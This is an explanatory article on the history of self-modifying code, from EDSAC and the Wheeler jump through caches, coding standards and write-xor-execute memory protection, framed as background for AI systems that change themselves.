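# What software engineering learned from banning self-modifying code, and what carries over to AI systems that change themselves

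## What self-modifying code is and why early programs used it

Self-modifying code is a program that changes its own instructions, or writes new ones, while it runs. Programmers of the late 1940s relied on it for everyday jobs such as adding up a list of numbers. Later programmers largely gave it up, and *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (Haigh, Priestley and Rope, 2014) notes that they have for decades considered it a serious breach of good manners. It survives in web browsers and operating systems, for example, mostly under controls that limit who may write new instructions and when the machine may run them. The subject has come back with AI systems that write, test and install changes to their own software or training. Whether the old controls suit these systems depends on what each control restricts, and understanding that requires knowing how a computer stores a program.

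### Instructions stored as numbers

A computer's memory is a row of numbered locations, and each location's number is its address. Each location holds a pattern of binary digits. On most machines, nothing in the pattern marks it as an instruction or a number. The machine executes the pattern if the control unit fetches it, and adds or subtracts it as a number if the arithmetic unit fetches it.

EDSAC, which ran its first programs at Cambridge in May 1949, is a convenient case because its instructions (its users called them orders) were so short. David Wheeler, in *The EDSAC Order Code*, sets out the format: 17 binary digits, of which the first five fix the operation, the next is spare, ten more give an address, and the last tells the machine whether the operand is a short or a long number. Wilkes, Wheeler and Gill, in *The Preparation of Programs for an Electronic Digital Computer* (second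 edition, 1957), use the order T 21 as an illustration. It moves the content of the accumulator, the register in which results build up, to location 21. In memory it looks like this:

00101 0 0000010101 0

That pattern, read as a whole number, is 20,522. Adding 2 gives 20,524, the pattern for T 22. (Adding 1 would change only the last binary digit, which is not part of the address.) A program that can write to memory can therefore turn one instruction into another by ordinary addition and store the result in place of the original.

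### Adding up a short list

An imaginary decimal machine illustrates why a programmer would want to write self-modifying code. Each memory location holds a four-digit number. When the machine executes that number as an instruction, the first digit is the operation and the other three are an address. The machine has one accumulator and no index register, the extra register that later machines supplied for stepping through lists. The program has to add three numbers, 7, 2 and 5, which are stored in locations 100 to 102.

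| Location | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6050 | LOAD 50: copy the running total into the accumulator |
| 2 | 1100 | ADD 100: add the number in location 100 |
| 3 | 3050 | STORE 50: copy the new total back to location 50 |
| 4 | 6002 | LOAD 2: copy the instruction in location 2 into the accumulator |
| 5 | 1051 | ADD 51: add 1 to it |
| 6 | 3002 | STORE 2: write the result over the old instruction |
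| 7 | 2052 | SUBTRACT 52: take away 1103 |
| 8 | 4001 | JUMP IF NEGATIVE 1: go back to location 1 if the result is below zero |
| 9 | 5000 | STOP |
| 50 | 0 | the running total |
| 51 | 1 | a constant |
| 52 | 1103 | the pattern for ADD 103, which marks the end of the list |

The first three instructions add a number from the list. The next three treat the instruction in location 2 as the number 1100, add 1, and store 1101 in its place, so on the next pass the machine executes ADD 101 instead of ADD 100. Instructions 7 and 8 test whether the address is past the end of the list.

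| Pass | Instruction obeyed in location 2 | Total | Location 2 afterwards | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ADD 100 | 7 | ADD 101 | −2, repeat |
| 2 | ADD 101 | 9 | ADD 102 | −1, repeat |
| 3 | ADD 102 | 14 | ADD 103 | 0, stop |

For three numbers, the trick makes the program longer than three separate ADD instructions would, but it shortens the program for longer lists. Wilkes and his co-authors use it to add fifty numbers in locations 250 to 299. Their order A 250 becomes A 251, then A 252, and the whole loop takes eight orders and two constants, where a straight sequence would take about fifty orders. EDSAC's store had 1,024 locations, which the program and its data shared, according to *Programming the EDSAC* (Herbert, 2022). Printing worked the same way. In a University of Cambridge tutorial, the program prints HELLO WORLD with a single print order, changing the order's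 address after each character.

John Mauchly, one of the two leading designers of the earlier machine ENIAC, made the general case for self-modifying code at a Harvard symposium in January 1947. Haigh and colleagues quote him as saying that the sequence of operations in a real problem would far exceed the memory, but that it consisted of shorter sequences that recurred with variations. A machine that could alter its own instructions would produce the variations itself, so the operator would not have to write each one out.

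The method causes a problem even in the small example. When the program stops, location 2 holds ADD 103, so a second run would start adding from the wrong place. Wilkes and colleagues fix this with two extra orders that copy a clean A 250 into position before the loop begins. They also advise programmers to put brackets on the coding sheet around any order that will change during the run. The brackets were not entered into the machine, but they warned people reading the sheet that those orders might not match what was in memory.

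### The Wheeler jump

A subroutine is a piece of a program that does one job, such as finding a square root, and that other parts of the program can call. The program enters a subroutine by jumping to its first instruction. Returning is harder, because the subroutine has to jump back to whichever place called it, and that differs from call to call. EDSAC at first had no instruction for this, so Wheeler had the subroutine write its own return instruction each time it ran.

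Suppose the main program wants to call, from location 200, a subroutine that occupies locations 500 to 530.

| Location | Order | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | A 200 | adds the content of location 200, which is this very order, into the empty accumulator |
| 201 | G 500 | jumps to location 500 if the accumulator is negative, which it is |
| 500 | A 3 | adds a constant kept in location 3, the pattern for U 2 |
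| 501 | T 530 | writes the result into location 530 and clears the accumulator |
| 502–529 | | the subroutine's real work |
| 530 | E 202 | jumps to location 202 if the accumulator is not negative |

The first order loads a copy of itself, which contains the address 200, so the subroutine has a record of where the call came from. The letter A has the numerical code 28, or 11100 in binary. Its leading 1 is also the sign digit, so the accumulator counts as negative and the jump in location 201 always happens. The subroutine then adds U 2 to the copy. U has the code 7, and 28 plus 7 is 35, but five binary digits can hold no more than 31, so 32 drops off the top and leaves 3, the code for E. The address goes from 200 to 202. The add order has now become E 202, a jump to the first instruction after the call. If the same subroutine is called from location 340, it plants E 342 instead.

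Location 530 needed a placeholder before the first call, and Wilkes and colleagues recommend a stop order. If a programming mistake kept the subroutine from writing its return order there, the machine would halt immediately instead of continuing into whatever followed in memory.

This device let one copy of a subroutine serve a whole program, and it let one subroutine call another. The Cambridge group built the first library of subroutines on punched tape. Loops, lists and subroutines on this machine all worked by self-modification, so it was an ordinary part of programming.

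### The 1945 design and its tag bit

Most computer builders learned of the idea of keeping instructions and data in one memory from *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (von Neumann, 1945). John von Neumann was a mathematician advising the Moore School at the University of Pennsylvania, where engineers had designed ENIAC and were planning its successor. The draft circulated under his name alone, but John Mauchly and his colleague J. Presper Eckert always maintained that the central idea was theirs.

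ENIAC was programmed with cables and switches, which all had to be set again for each new problem. It used almost 18,000 vacuum tubes and had special hardware for nearly everything, including a unit to coordinate loops, adaptors for conditional branches, and banks of switches for looking up tables. Von Neumann wanted a far simpler machine. He noted that instructions, tables and intermediate results all needed memory for different purposes, but found it "nevertheless tempting to treat the entire memory as one organ". Haigh and colleagues read this as an engineering economy, because the data would need a memory of unprecedented size, the instructions would take up little of it, and one mechanism could serve both.

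The simplification went so far that EDVAC, as the draft described it, would have had no conditional branch instruction, no hardware support for loops and no means of stepping through a table. A program would do all three by changing the address inside one of its own instructions. Godfrey and Hendry's *The Computer as von Neumann Planned It* reconstructs how a conditional jump would have worked. The machine tests the sign of an earlier result and selects one of two addresses accordingly. The program stores that address in the jump instruction that comes next, and the machine then obeys the jump. Von Neumann tried out his instruction set on a sorting program, which also rewrites addresses to reach the items it is sorting.

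But he put a limit on this. Each word of memory had 32 binary digits, one of which marked the word as a number (0) or an instruction (1). When a program stored something in a word marked as a number, it replaced the whole content. When it stored something in a word marked as an instruction, the hardware changed only the 13 digits of the address, so a program could turn ADD 100 into ADD 101 but could not turn an addition into a jump.

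This EDVAC could therefore have run the summing loop above, but not the Wheeler jump in its Cambridge form. Subroutines would still have worked, because a program could write a return address into an existing jump instruction. In a progress report of September 1945, Eckert and Mauchly listed calling subroutines among the reasons for allowing partial modification.

Later designs dropped the limit, including the one von Neumann's own group produced at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The EDVAC that the Moore School eventually built also differed greatly from the one in the draft, with 44-digit words and four addresses in every instruction. It is not clear why the tag disappeared. One plausible reason is that programs had to be loaded into memory somehow. Godfrey and Hendry point out that the draft never explains how instructions would get there, and presumably von Neumann left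 that to the input equipment. EDSAC used a program to do the loading, and a loading program has to be able to write complete instructions.

Haigh and colleagues argue that many later accounts get the history wrong by treating the free interchange of programs and data as the defining idea of the modern computer, with self-modification as its natural consequence. If the 1945 draft is the founding statement of the stored-program concept, they argue, then unrestricted code modification "is clearly not part of" that concept, since the design in the draft deliberately prevents it. Their research on ENIAC also supports their argument. In early 1948 a team working with von Neumann converted ENIAC to the new style of programming, and it ran a complex program with conditional branches, calculated addresses and a subroutine called from more than one place. The instructions were in read-only memory,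 so the program could not modify itself. It ran before June 1948, when the Manchester "Baby" ran what is usually credited as the first stored program.

The evidence against the historians' case is Mauchly's 1947 talk, in which he named the ability to modify stored instructions as part of one of three fundamental characteristics of the new machines and did not limit it to addresses. But the benefit he described was producing successive variations of a repeated sequence, which hardly needs more than address changes. On balance, the historians seem right about the 1945 design, but their case is weaker as an account of what computer builders believed two years later. Either way, the first published plan for a machine that could change its own program also contained a rule about which part of the program it could change.

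### Rewriting instructions and generating new ones

The definition of self-modifying code covers two distinct activities. A program can rewrite an existing instruction, as the summing loop does, or it can generate new instructions and then run them.

EDSAC's loader, a short program that its users called the initial input routine, both generated code and rewrote its own. It generated code by reading rows of holes from a paper tape, assembling each order in the accumulator, and writing the finished order to its place in the store. It did the writing with an ordinary T order, and it had to rewrite that T order to increase its address by one for each new order it stored.

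Haigh and colleagues conclude that code modification found its long-term place in systems software, not in loops and branches. They credit the computer scientist Alan Bromley with observing that every loader must insert instructions into memory and every operating system must overwrite one program's code with another's. Bromley thought the same held for compilers, which translate a program into machine instructions. Haigh and colleagues doubt that it holds for all compilers. Their doubt is reasonable, because a compiler that saves its output for later hasn't changed anything that is running. That reasoning doesn't apply to compilers that translate a program while it runs.

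The two activities differ in how much a reader can know before the program runs. Someone reading the summing program can list every instruction that location 2 will hold: ADD 100, ADD 101, ADD 102 and ADD 103. The loader's output depends on the tape, so studying the loader can't produce such a list. Confidence in generated code has to come from other measures, such as knowing who supplied the tape, checking the finished instructions before they run, or limiting what they can access.

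An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on its weights, which are numbers set during training, often many billions of them. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model: the prompts, tools, memory and tests, and the loop that repeatedly calls the model. The evaluator is the set of tests and scoring code that determines whether a change to the system is kept. A change to the scaffold is a program change in the sense that Wheeler would have recognised, but new weights can make the system behave quite differently without altering a line of the program.

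## Why programmers stopped using it

Programmers mostly stopped using self-modifying code without being forbidden to, so "ban" is a loose word for what happened. From 1949 onwards, computer designers gave them easier ways to do the same jobs, and later processors made changing an instruction slow and sometimes unreliable. Written rules came decades afterwards and covered particular languages and projects, such as the software of one fighter aircraft. Operating systems also restricted memory, but for security reasons. The order of events affects what lessons can be drawn, because a rule gets little testing when few people still want to do what it forbids.

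### Better hardware

The first substitute for self-modifying code, the index register, is almost as old as the practice. By April 1949, a month before EDSAC ran its first programs, engineers at the University of Manchester had added index registers to the machine that grew out of their "Baby". An index register holds a number that the processor adds to the address in an instruction when executing it. The loop that sums a list can then leave the instruction ADD 100 unchanged in memory. The machine adds the number in location 100 when the index register holds 0 and the number in location 101 when it holds 1, so the program needs to change only the register.

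The Manchester team called these registers B lines, because the letters A and C already stood for other parts of the machine. A program could load a B line, store it, subtract one from it and branch on its value, so B lines could also count the passes of a loop. According to the engineering history wiki ETHW, in its entry *Manchester University "Baby" Computer and its Derivatives, 1948-1951*, one of the first problems the registers solved was calculating with arrays without self-modifying code. The machine stored digits as spots of charge on cathode-ray tubes, and one tube could hold eight registers at about a fiftieth of the usual cost per digit. The team filed for a patent on 3 June 1949.

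Indirect addressing solved a similar problem. An instruction using it gives the address of a location that holds the address of the data. To reach a different item, the program changes the number stored in that location, which is ordinary data, and does not change the instruction.

Some instructions contained other values that a program might need to vary. John Mashey gives an example from IBM's System/360 mainframes in *self modifying code in OS's*, a set of Usenet posts from the 1990s. One System/360 instruction copied a block of characters and held the block's length in its second byte. If the length varied, a program could write it into that byte just before the instruction ran. The System/360 also had an EXECUTE instruction that made this unnecessary. It took a register and the address of another instruction. Inside the processor, it merged the register's last byte into that instruction's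 second byte and ran the result, leaving the instruction in memory unchanged.

The call stack replaced the Wheeler jump. A stack is an area of memory where each call places its return address on top and each return takes the top address off, so the subroutine no longer has to write the address into its own last instruction. A subroutine can also call itself safely. With a Wheeler jump, the second call would overwrite the only copy of the first call's return address.

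In an exchange with Jon on the Unix Heritage Society's mailing list, Noel Chiappa argued that self-modifying code belonged to the period when electronic gates were made of tubes, and that it became "as dead as the dodo" once machines had index registers, and plenty of registers in general. He allowed for a few small hacks, such as start-up programs that had to fit in tiny spaces. Jon added an exception from the Honeywell 516, where his group's floating-point software had to shift numbers by a varying number of places, but the machine's shift instruction had that number built in. The program rewrote the instruction because the alternative was a slower loop. Jon conceded that this would have been unnecessary on a machine that took the count from a register. His case supports Chiappa's explanation fairly well, since the practice survived where the hardware lacked a substitute.

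### One copy for several users

Time-sharing systems, which spread in the 1960s, let many people use one computer by switching rapidly between them. If twenty people were using the same text editor, keeping one shared copy in memory instead of twenty saved space, and memory was expensive. But a program that changes its own instructions is difficult to share.

Suppose two users share a program whose subroutines return by the Wheeler jump. The first user's call from location 200 makes the subroutine write a jump to location 202 into its last instruction. Before the subroutine finishes, the system switches to the second user, whose call from location 340 writes a jump to 342 in the same place. When the system returns to the first user, the subroutine finishes and jumps to 342, so the first user's work continues from the wrong point with no error message.

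Programmers call code re-entrant if several users, or several tasks of one user, can be partway through it at once. The simplest way to do this is to keep the instructions constant and give each user their own registers, stack and data. The operating system can then mark the shared instructions as read-only. Mashey notes that Unix and VMS, an operating system for Digital Equipment's VAX computers, generally ran programs this way.

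Read-only code also helped people who had no interest in sharing. Jon Elson, whose message Toby (2015) answered on a vintage-computer mailing list, had worked on such systems for about 40 years and wrote that they avoid many simple mistakes and crashes that are very hard to trace, because a program cannot overwrite its own instructions by accident. But Dave Wade, in the same thread, thought that a computer without self-modifying code was only a programmable calculator, even with index registers.

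### Stale instructions

Changing an instruction also stopped being reliable. The main reason is the cache, a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used parts of main memory close to the processor. Many processors have one cache for instructions and another for data, so that they can fetch both at once. Bramley (2013), in *Caches and Self-Modifying Code*, explains how this causes trouble on Arm processors, the kind in most phones. With an instruction from the summing loop in place of Bramley's own example, the sequence is as follows:

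1. The processor runs ADD 100, and the instruction cache keeps a copy.
2. The program writes ADD 101 to the same address. The new version goes into the data cache.
3. Main memory and the instruction cache still hold ADD 100.
4. The processor reaches the address again, finds a copy in the instruction cache and runs ADD 100.

The program keeps running and produces a wrong total. Worse, the same program can work on one run and fail on the next. The data cache will eventually write its contents to main memory, and the instruction cache may later reload from there, but the programmer has no practical way to know when.

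For the change to take effect, the program must write the new instruction from the data cache to main memory and wait for that to finish. Then it must invalidate the old copy in the instruction cache so that the processor fetches the instruction again. It must also clear any queue of pending writes and the processor's record of where recent jumps went. On the Arm processors that Bramley describes, ordinary programs have to ask the operating system to do this.

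Some machines gave ordinary programs no way to clear the instruction cache. John Reiser, who had written a well-known piece of code-generating graphics software at Bell Labs, complained in one of the threads with Mashey that the first systems built on the MIPS R2000 processor had this problem. To be sure that new instructions would run, a program had to execute 4,096 consecutive words of other instructions, which pushed everything else out of the cache. Mashey replied that he had worried about the problem during the R2000's design but could not find a solution that fitted.

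A pipelined processor can run a stale instruction even when its caches are correct, because it starts work on instructions before it has finished the earlier ones. In Mashey's example, a processor with four pipeline stages starts four instructions at a time, so 16 could be in progress at once. If one of them changes the next, the processor may already have fetched the old version.

The problem gets harder with several processor cores. Arm has an instruction that makes a core discard whatever it has already fetched, but Bramley (2025) points out in *Caches and Self-Modifying Code* that it affects only the core that runs it. Another core can continue with the old instructions until something makes it discard them too. Arm does let programs replace certain simple instructions, including direct jumps, without any coordination. Each time a core reaches one of these, it may run either the old version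 or the new one, even if it has already run the new one, and there is no time limit by which every core must have switched. If a program changes two instructions in this way, some cores may run an unintended mix of one old and one new.

Intel and AMD took a different approach for the x86 processors used in most PCs. The ancestor of these processors, the Intel 8086 of 1978, treated instructions and data as a single memory, and later models had to keep running software that relied on this. *Rage Against the Machine Clear*, by Ragab, Barberis and colleagues, describes how a modern x86 processor handles a program that changes its own instructions. The processor fetches instructions well ahead of time, so it may begin to execute stale ones. When it detects that the program has written to an instruction in its cache, it throws out everything in the pipeline, including the results of any stale instructions,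 goes back to the last instruction it completed, and fetches the new version. The program still gets the right answer, but the time spent on the discarded work is lost.

### What a change costs

In *SMaCk*, Son, Moghimi and Gulmezoglu (2025) measured the loss on Cascade Lake, an Intel server processor from 2019. They filled a small block of memory with instructions that do nothing, ran it to load it into the instruction cache, and timed a write to it. They repeated this 10,000 times, and did the same with the block in other parts of the memory system. A write took about 300 clock cycles when the block was in the instruction cache, about 200 more than when it was in the last-level cache, the large, slower cache that all the cores share. On an AMD Ryzen 5 the difference was about 150 cycles. The penalty applied even if the program never ran the changed instruction.

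At three billion cycles a second, a delay of 300 cycles lasts a tenth of a microsecond, which is negligible for a program that changes itself once. But a loop that changes an instruction on every pass is delayed each time, and a modern processor can complete several hundred simple instructions in 300 cycles. An index register does the same job with almost no delay, so changing the instruction, which once saved time, now makes the loop slower.

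The delay caused by modifying code grew as processors became more complex. Section *27.9 Self-modifying code (All processors)* (2000) of Agner Fog's optimisation manual lists the delay for running code immediately after changing it as about 19 cycles on the original Pentium, 31 on the Pentium MMX, and 150 to 300 on the Pentium Pro, Pentium II and Pentium III. Fog's figures are not strictly comparable with those of Son and colleagues, who timed only the write, but both are in the hundreds of cycles for the later designs. Mashey had warned in the 1990s that changing a single word could easily take that long. In its guide for the Pentium 4, Intel told programmers that self-modifying code would work correctly but slowly, and that they should avoid it. Even ordinary data could cause the same delay if a program kept it among its instructions, because the processor might not be able to distinguish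 it from code.

Mashey thought that nearly everything designers were doing to speed up processors made self-modification slower. It adds little or no delay on a simple machine that finishes each instruction before fetching the next. He had used it himself on the System/360, where he stored yes-or-no flags in jump instructions by switching the instructions between "always jump" and "do nothing". He objected to changing code in small pieces, and recommended that programs that had to generate instructions write them in large batches, so that the cache needed clearing only once per batch. In an earlier post, *Self-modifying code*, Mashey (1988) had written that there was "nothing wrong with generating code on the fly", and that the mistake was to assume that the machine did not have separate instruction and data caches.

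### Where it still paid

The drawbacks of self-modifying code came with caches and pipelines, which many small computers lacked. *The Lost Art of Assembly Programming* (2024) gives examples for the Z80, an 8-bit processor in many home computers of the 1980s. An instruction that loads a variable from memory takes three bytes, and the variable takes a fourth. If the programmer stores the value inside an instruction that loads a constant, the two take two bytes in total, and the processor makes one less trip to memory. The rest of the program updates the variable by writing to the second byte of that instruction.

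The same trick works for a program with several modes. The program writes the address of the current mode's code into a jump instruction, instead of storing a mode number and looking up the address in a table. On machines with a few kilobytes of memory, savings like these could determine whether a program fitted. Some processors had no instruction for jumping to a calculated address, so programs could only do this by rewriting a jump.

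Graphics programmers had a stronger case, because they wanted loops that ran millions of times with no unnecessary steps. *Programmed code generation*, a Usenet post of July 1988, explains that a drawing routine has to handle many combinations of conditions. A separate loop for every combination would use up memory quickly, and a few hundred nearly identical loops would be awkward to maintain. A program that generates only the loop it needs avoids both problems. Reiser reported that the method commonly made such code several times faster. In *Run time optimizations*, Haahr (1993) reported writing a routine of this kind that copied blocks of pixels on a Sun workstation at roughly the speed of the memory itself. These are programmers' reports on their own work, but the gains are large enough that it seems safe to conclude the method made graphics code faster.

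Self-modifying code could break when the hardware changed. In 1991 a new graduate joined Blue Sky Productions, which was making the computer game *Ultima Underworld*, and received the fastest PC in the office, with Intel's 486 processor. The game failed completely on it. As the graduate recalls in *The dangers of self-modifying code* (2011), the fault was in the texture mapper, which painted surfaces onto walls and floors. Chris Green had written it with a loop that used a constant where a normal loop would look up a variable. Before each use of the loop, the program replaced the constant with the current value, so the loop could run many times without a lookup. On the 486 the new values had no effect, and the graduate described the code as "Impossible to debug, but brilliant."

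In the story, the 486's instruction cache caused the failure, which is probably not quite right. According to Intel, a write to a cached instruction on the 486 changed both the cached copy and the one in memory, but the processor could still run an old version that it had fetched before the write. Even this does not fully explain a total failure, because according to Fog, a jump between the change and the changed code was enough to clear out the old instructions on a 486, and a loop jumps on every pass. The exact cause is uncertain, but a program that had run on the office's other PCs stopped working on a newer one. Intel later fixed this kind of fault in hardware. According to Intel, the Pentium checks whether a write affects an instruction that it has already fetched and, if so, discards what it fetched.

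Some programs for Motorola's 68000 processor also did not work properly on the 68020, which had an instruction cache that did not update itself. In a reply to Mashey, Dennis Ritchie, who created the C language, wrote that perhaps the main weakness of generating code on the fly was that it was hard to combine with portability, "even between this and next year's CPU chip". A company that sold software for several years could not rely on a trick that depended on the details of one processor.

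### The argument about readability

Programmers also objected that self-modifying code is hard to understand. A printed listing shows the instructions as they were at the start, but a person tracing a fault needs to know what they were when it occurred. Testing is harder too, because a test exercises the instructions in one state and the program may later run them in another. Wilkes and his colleagues were already dealing with this difficulty when they told programmers to put brackets around instructions that would change.

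It is much harder to find anyone who measured the effect. Lockheed Martin's *Joint Strike Fighter Air Vehicle C++ Coding Standards* (2005) says in one sentence that such code is error-prone and difficult to read, test and maintain, but offers no data. MITRE's *Excessive Use of Self-Modifying Code*, an entry in a catalogue of software quality problems, lists it as a fault that makes a program harder to understand. It cites a 1996 paper on assessing software quality but gives no figures and does not define "excessive". CVE Find's *Excessive Use of Self-Modifying Code* (2019) reproduces a related entry, which adds that the extra effort of understanding such code makes security flaws harder to find and fix. That is plausible, but the entry does not show how large the effect is. None of these documents points to an experiment that gave two groups of programmers the same task, one with self-modifying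 code and one without, and compared their mistakes.

The remaining evidence is programmers' experience, for example with the texture mapper and Reiser's graphics software. Ritchie recalled that Reiser's software had some bugs that no one could quite figure out how to fix, though he added that this sort of routine is notoriously tricky in any form. Both examples were highly optimised graphics code, which would have been difficult to debug anyway, so they do not show how much of the difficulty came from self-modification.

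Ed Nather defended programs that generate their own code. In a July 1988 exchange quoted in *Self-modifying code* (Keppel, 1988), he said that every argument he had heard against them assumed the "proper" answer in order to prove it. He asked whether programmers couldn't find a formal discipline to keep such code clean if they had to write it. *Programmed code generation*, from the same month, proposes one possible discipline, which is to keep the part of the program that generates code separate from the code it generates.

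Nather had a point, because the difficulty of reading self-modifying code depends a lot on what changes. *The Lost Art of Assembly Programming* accepts that no tool can translate self-modifying programs back into readable form in every case, but shows that the most common case is easy. If a program only changes a constant inside an instruction, both the tool and the reader can treat that constant as a variable stored in an odd place. A program that changes additions into jumps is harder to read. The readability argument is convincing for the second kind of program and rather weak for the first, but the written rules do not distinguish between them.

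### Manners, languages and written rules

Most programmers no longer had to decide whether to use self-modifying code. People who wrote in assembly language chose each instruction themselves and could choose to overwrite one. Programmers who moved to languages such as Fortran and C left that choice to a compiler, and an ordinary compiler produces a fixed set of instructions that uses index registers and a stack for jobs that once needed self-modification. The historians' phrase about good manners fits because most people could follow the norm without giving anything up. Those who still broke it were mainly specialists, who had norms of their own. Fog, writing for people who cared about every cycle, noted that self-modifying code was not considered good practice but might be justified by a considerable gain in speed, and the *Underworld* programmers admired the trick that had broken their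 game.

COBOL, a business language from around 1960, was unusual in having a statement for self-modification. The statement, ALTER, changes the destination of a GO TO statement elsewhere in the program. For example, a GO TO might lead to a start-up routine the first time it runs and, once the program has altered it, to the main work every time after that. ALTER modifies the program as it appears in the source code, although a compiler can implement it by storing the destination as data, without changing any instructions.

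ALTER has been slow to disappear. The 1985 standard classed it as obsolete and scheduled it for deletion at the next full revision, according to Micro Focus' *The ALTER Statement*. X/Open, a group of companies that promoted common standards for Unix systems, left it out of its version of COBOL. But Micro Focus went on supporting it fully, and IBM still documents it. IBM's *ALTER statement* warns that ALTER encourages unstructured programming and recommends EVALUATE, which does the same job. IBM also tells programmers not to use ALTER in recursive programs or in programs compiled for several threads, for the same reason that time-sharing systems needed code that didn't change. With one 64-bit option, IBM's compiler issues a diagnostic message wherever it finds the statement. Old business programs can run for decades, and removing ALTER from the compilers would break those that use it.

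The clearest prohibition is in Lockheed Martin's C++ rules of December 2005 for the software aboard the Joint Strike Fighter, the American combat aircraft also known as the F-35. The second rule reads, "There shall not be any self-modifying code." The word "shall" means that developers must follow the rule and that someone must verify, with a tool or by hand, that they have. A developer can break the rule if both the software engineering lead and the software product manager approve, but must always document the exception in the file that contains it.

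More recently, ISO/IEC (2023) set out a broader rule in its draft of an international catalogue of programming-language weaknesses. It advised against writing self-modifying code except in "extremely rare instances", and recommended keeping any justified use small and heavily documented. ISO/IEC acknowledged that earlier programmers needed the technique to overcome hardware limits, and it made allowances for code that a tool generates. The only related guideline listed in the draft is Lockheed Martin's. ISO/IEC (2024) published the finished standard in October 2024.

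Lockheed Martin's rule is hard to enforce. Perforce sells a tool that checks source code against such standards, and its *Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) C++ Coding Standards 2005* classes the rule as "not statically enforceable", along with 28 of the other 232 rules. The likely reason is that C++ programs write to memory through pointers, which are variables that hold addresses. ISO/IEC note that a pointer meant for data can hold the address of an instruction by mistake. A tool that reads only the source code can't always work out where a pointer will lead when the program runs. A human reviewer can look for deliberate self-modification, but the machine itself has to block accidental writes.

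## Write-xor-execute: memory that can be written or run, but not both

Operating systems began to restrict writable memory mainly because attackers were using it to run their own instructions inside other people's programs, an attack called code injection. Under write-xor-execute (W^X), a region of memory may be writable or executable, but not both at once. An attacker may still be able to put bytes into writable memory, but the processor will not run them there.

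### How code injection works

Suppose a program reserves 64 bytes on the stack for a user's name but doesn't check the length of the input. An attacker sends 200 bytes. The program copies all of them, overwriting what lies beyond the reserved space, which on most machines includes the current subroutine's return address. The attacker has replaced that address with one that points back into the 200 bytes, which contain valid instructions. When the subroutine returns, the processor runs them because, as on EDSAC, nothing in the bit pattern distinguishes an instruction from other data.

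The injected code has all the program's privileges, so an attacker who does this to a web server can read every file the server can read. Hovav Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, separates the attack into two tasks. The attacker has to divert the program from its normal course and then make it do what he wants. A stack overflow is only one way to do the first, and defences against diversion generally deal with one kind of bug at a time. W^X obstructs the second task, so it also helps against bugs that no one has found yet.

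### Page permissions

Processors manage memory in pages, which are blocks of typically 4,096 bytes. The operating system keeps a table with an entry for each page, recording where the page is in physical memory and whether the program may read it, write to it or execute it. In a program that follows W^X, the permissions look like this:

| Content of the page | Read | Write | Execute |
|---|---|---|---|
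| Instructions | yes | no | yes |
| Constants | yes | no | no |
| Variables | yes | yes | no |
| Stack | yes | yes | no |

The name is slightly imprecise. A strict "exclusive or" would require every page to be either writable or executable, but pages that hold constants are neither.

With these permissions, the attack on the 64-byte name goes differently:

1. The subroutine finishes, and the processor takes the attacker's address as the place to continue.
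2. To fetch the instruction there, the processor looks up the entry for that page, which belongs to the stack.
3. The entry does not permit execution. The processor raises an exception, which suspends the program and starts a routine in the kernel, the core of the operating system.
4. The kernel finds that the program tried to execute a page it had no permission to execute, and terminates it.

The attacker has still crashed the program, which may be a serious problem for its users, but has not gained control of it. The check adds very little work because the processor has to look up the page anyway. *Kernel W^X Improvements In OpenBSD* (Larkin, 2015) describes W^X as a policy that the operating system enforces through the processor's hardware, so both have to support it.

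For a long time, much of the hardware could not make memory readable without also making it executable. Theo de Raadt, who leads the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, explains in his talk *Synthetic Memory Protections* that older memory hardware had only two permission bits per page, one to make the page valid and one to make it writable. A program could read and execute any valid page, so all its data was executable.

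### From one patch to most computers

The first defences covered only the stack. A programmer known as Solar Designer wrote a patch for the Linux kernel that made the stack non-executable, and defended it in *Non-executable stack patch* (June 1997). He already knew that an attacker could get around it by sending the address of a function the program had already loaded, instead of sending instructions. He called the patch "by no means a complete solution", but thought it worth having because the attacker would need to know exactly which version of the system's standard library the victim had. A wrong guess would crash the victim's web browser, for example, and the user was unlikely to keep returning to the page that crashed it.

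Two months later he published a working attack of this kind. His message, *Getting around non-executable stack (and fix)* (1997), included a partial fix that moved the shared libraries to addresses containing a zero byte. C uses a zero byte to mark the end of a piece of text, so most overflows could no longer write such an address and continue past it. He admitted that some attacks would still work.

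PaX, a set of Linux kernel patches first released in October 2000, extended the protection to the heap, the area from which a program takes memory as it needs it. Common PC processors of the time could not block execution on individual pages, so PaX used other processor features to get the same effect. It offered two methods, with different trade-offs between speed and usability.

OpenBSD followed in January 2003, and its developers named the rule. In the announcement, *recent security changes in openbsd* (2003), de Raadt listed eight processor families. Four could enforce execute permission properly and two could not enforce it. On the remaining two, which included the ordinary PC, the system could protect the stack and little else. The PC processor could only divide a program's memory at a single address and allow execution below it but not above.

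Much of the effort went into changing the programs. Programs that used shared libraries contained two tables that the system sometimes overwrote, and these tables were in memory that was both writable and executable. The OpenBSD developers gave the tables their own segments. They also moved constants out of the executable part of each program, since a constant may happen to match an instruction that an attacker could use. De Raadt reported that only the text editor Emacs had needed a workaround.

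The hardware obstacle disappeared when AMD added a no-execute (NX) bit for each page to its 64-bit processors and Intel added an equivalent called XD. Microsoft used the bit in Windows XP Service Pack 2 in 2004, under the name Data Execution Prevention (DEP).

Kernels took longer than ordinary programs to adopt W^X. In late 2014, more than ten years after OpenBSD announced W^X for programs, Larkin found that much of its kernel data was still executable. He expected to fix this in a month, but the work lasted until August 2015, largely because the code that managed pages on older PCs was dated and didn't support the NX bit. On 64-bit PCs, he then looked for OpenBSD code that needed the old, looser permissions and found none.

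### The weak rule and the strong rule

A program can obey W^X at every moment and still run new instructions. It writes them to a page, has the operating system replace the page's write permission with execute permission, and then jumps to them. The weak form of the rule allows this because it only forbids a page from having both permissions at once. The strong form prevents it by never letting a page that has been writable become executable.

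| Request by the program | Weak rule | Strong rule |
|---|---|---|
| Make a page writable and executable at once | refused | refused |
| Write to a page, then make it executable | allowed | refused |
| Make existing code writable, change it, then make it executable again | allowed | refused |
| Load code from a file | allowed | allowed |

PaX added the strong rule in November 2000, in a feature called MPROTECT. It describes each page by whether it is writable, is executable, may become writable, and may become executable. Of the 16 possible combinations, PaX lists six that leave no way to bring in new code. Linux already ruled out two of these, so PaX restricts pages to the other four. In practice, a page can be writable or executable during its lifetime, but not both. The one exception is for shared libraries whose instructions the loader has to adjust when it places them in memory. An attacker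 who can create a file on the machine and make the program load it can also still bring in new instructions. PaX left that problem to other controls on who may write files.

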